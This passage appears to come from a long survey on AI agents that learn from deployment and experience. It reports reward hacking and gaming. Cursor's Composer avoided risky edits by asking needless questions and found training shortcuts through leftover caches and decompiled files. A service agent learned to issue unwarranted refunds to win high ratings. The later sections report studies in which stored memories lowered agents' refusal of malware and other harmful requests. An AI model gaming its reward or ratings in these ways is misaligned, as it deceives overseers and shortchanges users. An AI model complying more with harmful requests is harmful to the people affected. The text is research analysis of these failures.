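In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being good, even if the request is clear. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until the team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

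Cursor doesn't say what the change was. One option would be a penalty of 0.2 for each question, so that asking scores higher than editing only when the chance of a good edit is below 40%. The right penalty is hard to choose because a high one would teach the model to guess when a request really is ambiguous.

Composer could also look better in an A/B test by avoiding risky edits. Suppose users make 80 easy requests, where they keep 80% of edits, and 20 hard ones, where they keep 30%. If Composer edits the code every time, users keep 70 of 100 edits. If it asks a question for every hard request instead, they keep 64 of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 70% to 80%, but users keep six fewer edits. A developer should therefore also measure kept edits per request.

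Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, since real users have work to finish and will object. This is only partly convincing, because it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both hacks arose because it didn't. Many users will answer a needless question rather than object, and only monitoring revealed the decline in editing.

### What later versions changed

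Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, with a more precise method for correcting mistakes such as bad tool calls. In a run with hundreds of calls, one call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that the trainer now inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the faulty turn. With the hint in its context, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability. The trainer then updates the model so that, for that turn only, its probabilities without the hint move closer to those with it.

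This is on-policy distillation, which Safactory also offers, except that the teacher is the same model given a hint. This method doesn't need a stronger model, but something has to find the faulty turn and write the hint. That is easy when the environment returns "Tool not found" and much harder when the mistake is a bad plan.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of these tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. Composer 2.5 found shortcuts here too. In one task it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in another it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find these cases.

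The announcement doesn't mention live training, so it is unclear how much that contributed to the new model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares models, ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task. But these rankings can't separate the effect of live training from the effects of the synthetic tasks, the hints or the underlying open model, Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor acknowledged using Kimi for Composer 2 only after users had found out.

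Cursor has since used its records for slower training too. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between developers and agents. The training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, so Cursor left that benchmark out of the published results. A leak like this would be more serious in the five-hour loop, where CursorBench helps decide whether users get a new version.

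Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Changing the harness instead

Most companies that run agents can't retrain the model, but they can use production records to improve the harness. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* describes how. The developer records an agent's runs and collects comments on them from people and a language model. A model turns the comments into tests that the developer can rerun. A tool called HALO then analyzes the runs, comments and test results, ranks possible changes to the harness, and writes instructions for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which makes the changes. OpenAI suggests that developers approve the changes at first and automate more as they come to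 trust the tests.

In OpenAI's example, an agent reviews a fictional software company for a possible buyer. The board's presentation gives annual recurring revenue of $43.0 million, while the finance department's file gives $36.9 million. If the agent reports the board's figure, a reviewer's objection can become a test and then an instruction to prefer the finance file.

The example also shows, apparently by accident, why people should check the tests. The finance file lists the opening revenue and the year's gains and losses, which add up to $29.08 million (21.58 + 8.1 + 3.2 − 1.1 − 2.7), not $36.9 million. A test that required $36.9 million would pass an agent that copied the figure and might fail one that noticed the discrepancy.

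OpenAI's demonstration uses five runs on invented data, which are enough to explain the method but too few to find uncommon failures. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs has only a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs.

LithosAI's *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026), a workshop paper, describes ALP, a system that automates more of the search. ALP saves a sample of recent user requests and gives a language-model judge a short set of criteria. Another model then proposes versions of the agent, each with one change to its prompt, tools, structure or choice of model. ALP runs every version on the saved requests, away from real users, and discards any that another version beats on both success and cost. It makes further changes to the remaining versions and tries combining the changes that helped. A person then decides whether to put one of the versions into production.

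LithosAI tested ALP on two benchmarks in place of live traffic:

| Benchmark | Original agent, cost per task | Best agent found, cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.8%, $0.55 | 79.0%, $0.24 |
| TerminalBench | 64.0%, $1.31 | 80.1%, $0.53 |

On TerminalBench, changes to the harness alone raised the success rate to 77.5%. Sending easier tasks to a cheaper model then cut the cost and raised the success rate slightly further.

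The savings are too large to be luck, but the success rates are probably somewhat inflated, because ALP chose the best agent on the same tasks that LithosAI used to score it. Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 64% and each attempts 89 tasks. If the results on each task were independent, the highest score would average about 73%. Real agents tend to repeat their results on a given task, so the bias should be smaller, but it could explain much of the 3.2-point gain on SWE-bench. LithosAI ran only one search per benchmark, and it warns that a language-model judge in production would be noisier than the benchmarks' tests.

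Replaying saved requests also brings back the problem of simulated users. The user's first message is the same for every version of the agent, but their second message responds to what the original agent did. If a new version asks a different question, the recording won't include the user's answer, so the answer has to be simulated.

### Do laboratories waste what deployment could teach?

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that 30–50% of an AI laboratory's computing goes to serving users and does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet deployment reveals the mistakes a model makes in real organisations.

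Patel's argument depends on how slowly models learn from each example. Reinforcement learning works well in coding because a thousand agents can attempt the same problem in identical copies of a repository. Amazon would block a thousand agents testing its checkout, but developers can build copies of shops and email programs, and he expects this to become easy once models can write good ones. But nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the first five years of a business a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. To learn such work from experience, a model has to learn from a few real attempts.

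Cursor's loop supports the first half of this argument by showing that a company can train a model on data from deployment every day. It supports the second half less well, because coding is already easy to simulate, feedback usually arrives within an hour, and each update uses billions of tokens, whereas a model learning legal work might have only a handful of court cases.

Noisy rewards are one reason to doubt that more deployment data would solve the problem. Suppose users keep good edits 70% of the time and bad ones 30% of the time. A one-point rise in the share of good edits then raises the share kept by only 0.4 points. When the rate is around 50%, detecting that change takes 245,000 cases per version, compared with 39,200 without the noise. More data can compensate for this random noise, but it can't correct a systematic error, such as users keeping code with a security flaw that none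 of them notice.

Privacy is another difficulty. A company may not want a shared model to learn from its unpublished code, which the model could later reproduce for a competitor. If only some customers agree to training, the model will adapt to their habits rather than everyone's. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations, which might keep the data separate but would leave each version with much less to learn from.

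Long contexts might make some of this training unnecessary. Patel explains that supporters of this view hope a model could hold six months of experience at a company in its context and learn the job there. Composer 2 can already work beyond its 200,000-token window. Cassano says it learned during reinforcement learning to summarise its work and continue from the summary, for millions of tokens in all. Patel objects that models tend to get worse at long contexts, and that a context which grows with every user isn't sustainable. He also thinks compressing experience into weights helps a model generalise.

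For now, notes and summaries look more practical for a single organisation. An organisation that makes 1,000 requests a week would need about a year and a half to detect a one-point improvement in its own version of the model.

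## Benchmarks that test whether agents learn across tasks

An organisation can test whether an agent learns on the job without a year and a half of requests, by giving two copies of the agent the same series of tasks and letting only one keep its files and memory. Researchers built several benchmarks around this comparison in 2026. Agents usually did better with their past experience than without it. The gain was large when a task required information found only in earlier sessions, but close to zero when an agent without that experience had time to work everything out itself.

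### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks in order and completes four of the first ten and seven of the last ten. It may have learned something from the earlier tasks, but the later tasks may have been easier, the agent may have made more attempts at each of them, or their prompts may have contained part of the answer.

Benchmarks with levels have the same ambiguity. In the main setting of *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents must pass each level to unlock the next. An agent that reaches level ten may have learned from the first nine levels, or may have been able to pass level ten from the start.

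The remedy is a *matched run*, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with the same tools and time limit but no access to past experience. The *gain* on task t is the difference in reward,

gₜ = rₜ(with experience) − rₜ(without experience).

An agent might complete four of its first ten tasks and seven of the next ten. If the matched run does the same, the agent has gained nothing from experience. If the matched run completes four of ten in both halves, experience has raised the agent's completion rate in the second half by 30 percentage points. Easy tasks and leaky prompts help both runs, so their effects largely cancel. The effect of extra attempts cancels only if both runs make the same number of attempts.

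Raw gains can make strong agents look like poor learners, because they have less room to improve. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore divide the average gain by that room:

normalised gain = (r̄ₑ − r̄₀) / (r_max − r̄₀),

where r̄ₑ and r̄₀ are the average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. A rise from 0.80 to 0.85 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.55 are both 25% of the available improvement.

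### Backward transfer

An agent can gain on new tasks while getting worse at old ones. *Backward transfer* measures this as the mean change on earlier tasks between first learning them and the end of the series,

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ (R_{T,i} − R_{i,i}),

where T is the number of tasks, R_{j,i} is the score on task i after the agent has learned task j, and the sum covers every task except the last. Suppose an agent scores 0.70 and 0.60 on its first two tasks just after learning each of them. After the third task, it scores 0.55 and 0.65 on the same two. The changes are −0.15 and +0.05, so the backward transfer is −0.05.

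The average doesn't show that one old task improved. An agent that never learns also has a backward transfer of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the gain. Researchers call the ability to learn new things *plasticity* and the ability to keep old ones *stability*. An agent that rewrites its notes after every task may adapt quickly but lose advice it still needs.

Testers also have to retest the earlier tasks that the agent failed. If they retest only the tasks it completed, chance failures will look like forgetting, as they can with CoEvolve's forgetting signal.

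### Research agents with and without their past

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* applies the matched comparison to machine-learning research. The benchmark has nine series of three to five related problems. In one series, the agent forecasts readings from electricity transformers, recorded hourly in some datasets and every 15 minutes in others. In another, it looks for five equations, most of which become simpler after a similar change of variables. The fourth lacks the expected symmetry, which exposes agents that reuse the change of variables without checking that it applies.

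The agent usually has 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and submit solutions, and it must choose one solution as final. The researchers score every solution afterwards on hidden data. They also give the datasets neutral names so that an agent can't recognise a well-known dataset and recall its solution.

The persistent agent keeps its session and all its files from one problem to the next, while the reset agent starts each problem with a new session and an empty workspace. The comparison excludes the first problem in each series, which can't benefit from experience, leaving 32 problems per agent.

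The main measure rewards finding good solutions early. If best(t) is the highest hidden score among the solutions submitted by time t, and B is the time limit, then

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt.

Before the first valid solution, best(t) is zero. Suppose both agents submit one solution worth 0.8, the persistent agent after 6 minutes and the reset agent after 15. Their values of U are 0.8 × 24/30 = 0.64 and 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The persistent agent leads by 24 points on a 100-point scale, although both solutions are worth the same.

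All five agents did better on this measure when their state persisted:

| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, persistent and reset | Gain in U | Gain with equal numbers of solutions | Gain from first valid solution onwards | Same, minus first solution's score | Gain in final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 and 18.7 | +21.3 | +1.7 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 | +20.9 | +6.5 | +6.6 | −0.2 | +7.6 |
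| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 and 11.1 | +7.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 and 8.5 | +6.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 and 9.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +0.5 | −3.2 | +0.2 |

If persistence made no difference, five independent gains would all be positive about one time in 32, so the general effect is probably real. The size of each agent's gain is less certain. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its gain in U varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the whole gain for two of the agents. They had only one pair of runs for each of the other agents.

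Most of the gain from persistent state came from reaching a first valid solution sooner. Kimi K3 submitted its first valid solution 9.2 minutes earlier when its state persisted. At a typical score of about 73 points, those minutes account for roughly 73 × 9.2/30, or 22 points, slightly more than its entire gain. When the researchers measured time from each run's first valid solution, only Sonnet 4.6 still gained substantially from persistent state. Comparing runs after equal numbers of solutions gave nearly the same result.

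Sonnet's remaining advantage came from better first solutions, since no agent was ahead after the researchers also subtracted the first solution's score. This control is arguably too strict as a test of learning, because a better first attempt may be the result of learning from earlier problems, and it leaves less to improve afterwards. Still, the result suggests that experience gave agents a better start without making them better at the research that followed.

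Reset agents mostly caught up by the deadline. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the persistent agents' best solutions were ahead by 24.0 points on average. The lead fell to 15.7 points halfway through, 6.5 at three-quarters and 1.2 at the end.

Sonnet 4.6 is the exception, with final results 7.6 points better on average across the nine series. But two of the series, the equations and a set of energy forecasts, account for 87% of the total improvement. Its average improvement across the other seven was about 1.2 points.

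A further experiment casts doubt on the energy result. Agents started each forecasting problem in a fresh session, with only written cards to carry over lessons from earlier problems. Some agents got cards from the same series, and others got cards from an unrelated one. Relevant cards improved Sonnet's final result by 14.7 points compared with no cards, but unrelated cards improved it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.8 points. The content of the lessons therefore seems to have made little difference to these final results. Perhaps any set of cards leads agents to work more carefully, or perhaps the runs without cards scored low by chance.

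The same kind of lesson can help or hurt in individual runs. In one forecasting problem, the agent had a card with advice to look for a daily pattern that repeats every 96 steps. The agent checked the new data, found a period of 288 steps instead, and kept the general method. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated cards.

Opus 5 applied a sound lesson too strictly. On its first problem in another series, it started a long set of experiments and had no solution by the deadline. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes before trying anything else. On a later problem, it followed the rule, trained a simple model on part of the data and explored little. The reset agent combined 11 models and scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect, against 0.978 for the persistent agent. Competition for the same computer also affected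 these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether earlier tasks have anything to teach

An agent can't show that it learns from experience if its earlier tasks are irrelevant to its later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing two kinds of task series in coding, research and language reasoning. In the *compositional* series, the agent can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks in later ones, but this isn't guaranteed in the *naive* series.

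The naive series did little to distinguish between memory designs, while the compositional series showed more clearly which designs learned new things well. This is because the measured difference between designs shrinks when fewer tasks are related to earlier ones. Suppose one design raises success on related tasks by 20 points and another by 10. The two differ by 10 points overall if every task is related to an earlier one, but by only 2 if a fifth are, which few benchmarks could detect.

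Shu and colleagues also found that memory often helped little in the naive series and on held-out tasks, and could make agents worse. They conclude that memory designs need to balance plasticity with stable reuse. The design that performs best on closely related tasks may therefore be a poor choice for an agent whose tasks vary.

Asawa and colleagues likewise designed tasks that give the agent something to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns a higher reward for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five domains include sales forecasting, poker and monitoring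 radio channels.

They compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest leaves the whole conversation in the model's context. Others have the model keep its own notes, or use Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, or ACE, which updates a written playbook after each problem. The table gives the normalised gains:

| Form of experience | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
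|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | not tested | 20.2% | not tested |
| ACE | not tested | 8.6% | not tested |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation outperforms dedicated memory systems, but their results vary by model. Keeping the whole conversation did better with Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4, it beat notes and ACE but only matched Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes did slightly better, though the difference is small enough to be chance. ACE was the most expensive system, at about $63 per full run.

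An agent can gain a lot from experience and still not perform well. Sonnet 4.6 with notes gained 18.2%, but its reward was only 3.5% on a scale where zero is GPT-5.4 with no experience. The notes mostly made up for Sonnet's weak baseline. Sonnet with the whole conversation had a reward of 22.3%.

Even the best system improved clearly in only some domains. It gained almost nothing on poker, work in an unfamiliar code repository, or forecasts from disease studies. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

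To separate stability from plasticity, the researchers measured gain after the environment changed. They count gain on the first problem after a change as stability, because it must come from older knowledge that still applies. They count gain on the following problems as plasticity, because it also reflects what the agent has learned since the change. GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation had almost no stable gain, so it largely had to relearn after each change. Sonnet 4.6 with notes was the most stable but adapted less well to new information.

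Checking memories against the environment may help with wrong beliefs. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that can query the environment while it turns a past run into a stored record. In one database task, an agent with no memory failed after seven queries. An agent with memories taken only from past runs succeeded after nine, and an agent with a memory the system had verified by querying the database succeeded after two. Across a larger set of changing database tasks, curated memory raised the pass rate from 39% to 70%.

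This doesn't contradict Asawa and colleagues, because the 39% is for an agent without the memory, not for one that kept its whole conversation. In their tests, an agent with Mem0 also did much better than one with no experience.

### Remembering across fresh sessions

A personal assistant can't keep every conversation in context for months. Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAST-Bench*, therefore clear the conversation between tasks, so an agent can improve only through what it stored in memory, skills or files. The benchmark has 26 scenarios made up of 204 tasks, called episodes, with four roles:

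- *Cold* episodes show what the agent does before it has any relevant experience.
- *Learn* episodes give it a fact, a procedure or a correction to keep.
- *Evaluation* episodes require that knowledge in a later session without repeating it.
- *Control* episodes remove the earlier information or add something misleading, such as an outdated memory or the wrong skill.

For example, a learn episode might state that a manager must approve expenses over $50. The evaluation episode would then present a $70 receipt without mentioning the rule. If an agent sends the receipt to the manager even when a control episode removes the rule, its success doesn't show that it remembered the rule.

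The cold episode is a poor baseline because it is a different task and may be easier or harder. Xue and colleagues instead run each evaluation episode twice, with and without access to stored experience. They tested seven models in an agent framework called Hermes. The gains for four of them, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Remembering facts | Reusing procedures | Looking up stored information | Replacing old information | Overall |
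|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 |

Stored experience helped far more with facts than with procedures. A capable model can often reconstruct a technical procedure, but it can't deduce a particular user's preferences. Gains from looking things up were small, even though the benchmark stored the answers before those scenarios began. Agents may often have failed to look, especially since each scenario also offered a plausible default answer.

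Each agent also receives a score for evidence that it saved, retrieved and updated the right information. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13 from experience, but their evidence scores were 0.64 and 0.57, respectively. The evidence score can help a developer decide what to fix, since an agent that succeeds without opening its memory won't benefit from better memory.

Xue and colleagues used these diagnoses to build a modified version, Hermes+. It raised the evidence score from 0.64 to 0.73, but it raised the overall gain only from 0.13 to 0.15, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. This result only weakly supports their claim of a higher average gain, although the gain on replacing old information reached 0.24.

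### Forgetting without learning

An agent can get worse at old tasks even if its weights and memory stay the same. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) shows this by gradually adding tools, skills or specialist agents to the harness. The benchmark has 17 series of three to six stages each, based on 802 tasks, and adds commonly used capabilities before rarer ones. The harness keeps everything a task needs, but the agent has to find it among more alternatives as the harness grows.

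In the main test, a fresh agent with no memory attempts the old and new tasks at every stage. Any consistent decline on the old tasks must therefore come from the larger harness. The researchers call this *harness-induced forgetting*, though "distraction" might be a more accurate term because the agent starts without memory.

Even mild distraction can matter because errors compound. If similar new tools reduce an agent's accuracy per choice from 99% to 97%, its chance of making ten correct choices in a row falls from 90% to 74%.

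The website for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reports a worst backward transfer of −34.7%, which came from adding specialist agents on tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Ke and colleagues use a relative version of backward transfer, so the figure appears to mean that the agents lost about a third of their earlier performance, as in a fall from 0.60 to 0.39. Delegation probably makes this case harder, because the lead agent has no tools of its own and must choose and coordinate the right specialists.

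New tools alone caused a smaller decline. In a separate comparison, Ke and colleagues report drops of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for specialist agents. The 46.4% drop is larger than the worst backward transfer, so they must have calculated these drops differently.

Letting agents learn between stages didn't reliably improve their performance. One memory method improved results on business tasks with a growing set of tools, but on Agents' Last Exam most methods did about as well as agents without memory, or worse. Several methods preserved performance on old tasks but made agents worse at using new capabilities. For example, a routing rule that was right when there were five tools may keep sending the agent to an old tool after a better one is added.

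A developer who sees old tasks fail after an update should therefore test a fresh agent in the new harness before blaming the original agent's memory. Developers can also retest old tasks when choosing which updates to adopt. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) reports that successive improvements on Terminal-Bench 2.0 accumulated only when the optimisation process guarded against regressions.

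### Why the results differ

The benchmarks all show that storing experience and using it well are separate abilities. Agents with the right information failed to retrieve it, applied it too broadly or kept it after it had become wrong. The results appear to conflict on how much experience helps, since it made a large difference in PAST-Bench but hardly changed final results for most of the research agents.

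The most likely reason is that the benchmarks differ in how much an agent without experience can recover. In PAST-Bench, it can only guess at a preference that the user stated in an earlier session. In the database task, it can rediscover the meaning of a column, but doing so uses up queries. The research agents receive all the data they need with each problem, so a reset agent loses time rather than information. An experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on one series supports this explanation. The persistent agent's advantage in final results shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to 30 and then 60.

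The results on outdated information also seem to conflict. Agents in PAST-Bench gained a lot from stored corrections, while those tested by Asawa and colleagues often kept wrong beliefs. But agents in PAST-Bench are told what has changed. In the database task, the agent has to infer from unexpected results that its knowledge is out of date, which is harder and probably closer to what happens when a website changes without notice.

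Gains from experience may also depend on how strong the model is. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best from a fresh start on the research problems, and experience did not improve their final results, perhaps because they had less left to learn. If so, a benchmark could show smaller gains from experience as models improve, even if their ability to learn stayed the same.

These series of problems are all short compared with months of work. The research agents had at most four earlier problems to draw on in the main test, and the tasks in *Continual Learning Bench* have tens of problems each. In a small test with one run per condition, GPT-5.4 made better first attempts after two, four or six earlier problems than with none, but after six its U was 31 points lower than a fresh agent's.

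## Experiments in which learning from experience made agents less safe

Stored experience can affect how an agent handles dangerous requests, as well as how often it completes tasks. One coding agent refused 99% of requests for malware before it saved strategies from ordinary bug fixes, and 54% afterwards. In a later experiment, all seven models tested became less safe, but by smaller amounts, even though every lesson came from a harmless task. The most likely reason is that such lessons describe how to complete tasks and never when to refuse. Warnings in the prompt, examples of refusals and programs that screen lessons can all reduce the risk, but none eliminates it.

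### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. Several of them work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built Safactory. They describe an agent θ by four parts that it can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. After a run with trajectory τ and feedback r, an update rule f produces the next version,

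θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

Designers normally choose f to improve performance on tasks. If the feedback contains nothing about safety, an update that makes the agent less safe carries no penalty.

Training a model can make it less safe even when the training data look harmless. Absolute-Zero trains a model on coding problems that the model writes itself. All the models trained this way became less safe, although Shao and colleagues examined the problems one of them wrote and found nothing harmful. A computer-use agent that practised on its own failures stopped avoiding phishing sites.

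To study tool reuse, the researchers gave agents pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack an archive in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive that could overwrite system files. Depending on the model, the agent acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of 25 cases. The test didn't include agents that write a new tool each time, so the result is better evidence of how often models write insecure code than of the effect of reuse. Agents were also poor at vetting other people's code. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects, the most careful of six models refused to turn them into tools only 7.3% of the time.

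An optimiser called AFlow rearranged the steps of a coding agent and produced a workflow that generates three solutions and chooses one. The agent's refusal rate on malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Choosing among three attempts could explain much of the drop. If the new workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, and the attempts are independent, it should refuse 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%. Attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so other changes may have contributed. But Shao and colleagues also found that the selection step favoured more detailed answers, which would tend to eliminate refusals.

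### A coding agent with a memory

To test the effect of memory, the researchers ran SE-Agent, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and had it summarise what it had learned. They then gave the model 160 requests for malware, such as ransomware and spyware, with and without those summaries in its prompt.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
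| Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Malware requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| SWE-bench problems solved | 46.0% | 60.0% |

The agent refused 72 fewer requests, but only 32 more succeeded. In the other 40 cases, it presumably wrote incomplete or incorrect code. A developer who watched only the SWE-bench score would have seen the agent solve seven more of the 50 problems and adopted the memory.

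The lessons themselves may not have caused the decline. The prompt without memory described the model only as a helpful coding assistant, while the prompt with memory was much longer and also encouraged the model to use strategies from earlier successes to complete the current task. Either change might discourage refusals, whatever the lessons contain.

### The service agent that gave refunds

An agent can also learn a shortcut to a good rating from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a new request and six past interactions, three successful and three unsuccessful. In the customer service cases, success meant a customer satisfaction score of at least 90, and refunds had the best record. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a refund instead of explaining the policy.

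The table shows how many responses a language-model judge labeled unsafe in one round of the test. Human judges disagreed with its labels on at most two cases per model.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
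| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Without the memory, no model gave an unsafe response. The researchers suggest that high stakes in medicine and finance make models fall back on their safety training. The finance results fit that explanation (one user wanted to steal from a grandmother's retirement account), but the models failed 50 of 70 medical cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot.

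The zero rate is good evidence that the memory caused the behaviour. But the researchers wrote these memories so that the wrong action had the best record, and an agent might never collect such a memory by itself. So they also ran a simulation in which a language model played the customers and a service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B stored the ratings it received. They tested the agent on 10 queries every 10 rounds.

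The agent behaved steadily until round 60, when its unsafe responses rose abruptly. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and the researchers conclude that it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. This resembles the reward hacking in Composer's training, except that the agent's weights never changed. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on reading the logs of one simulation. A stronger test would restore the agent from a snapshot at round 50, delete the memory of that refund and rerun the remaining rounds. A developer who had approved the agent at round 50 would have missed the problem.

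### Lessons from harmless tasks only

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether an agent can become less safe when none of its past experience rewarded bad behaviour. They used two memory systems from the ReasoningBank experiments, ReasoningBank and AWM, which in this study used a fixed set of workflows extracted in advance.

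Web agents learned from ordinary WebArena tasks, then faced 100 harmful requests from BrowserART and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. Household agents, which plan actions for a simulated robot, learned from 269 harmless tasks in SafeAgentBench, then faced 269 hazardous ones. The table gives the percentage of attacks (usually just harmful requests from the user) that succeeded before and after the agents received AWM's workflows.

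| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
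| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. Several of the individual increases are small enough to be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that all 21 comparisons would show an increase by chance. The effect is much smaller than in the malware experiment.

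With ReasoningBank, the researchers tracked the change by testing web agents after every 10 steps of learning and household agents after every 20. Attack success typically rose early and stayed high, and it did not return to its original level for any model.

One agent, based on Qwen3-32B, also ran for more than 800 steps, where a step appears to be one completed task rather than one tool call. The success rate of attacks against it on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise is weak evidence that safety keeps declining. It does suggest an agent won't recover just by gathering more experience of the same kind.

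### Is a bias towards acting the cause?

Zhao and colleagues argue that lessons from harmless tasks make agents more inclined to act. An agent that has learned from 269 harmless household tasks has no examples in which it should have refused. In one case, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, which is a fire hazard. The agent planned how to do it, citing advice it had retrieved about activating key components and breaking a task into steps, which is sensible for most chores.

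Annotators examined cases in which adding lessons turned a safe response into an unsafe one. They blamed most of these on the lessons' instructions for completing tasks. But they attributed 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, to lessons that fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had looked safe before only because it couldn't produce a usable plan. These lessons made it more competent rather than less cautious, although the result is just as dangerous.

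The annotators also had to choose one of three explanations, all of which attributed the unsafe responses to the lessons. ReasoningBank's agents generate text partly at random, so some responses would probably have changed from safe to unsafe on a second attempt even without any lessons.

Experiments that change the prompt provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of about the same length. The table averages their results for five models:

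| Attack success | BrowserART | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 41.2% | 23.3% |
| ReasoningBank's lessons | 53.4% | 29.9% |
| Longer instructions instead | 42.6% | 22.7% |

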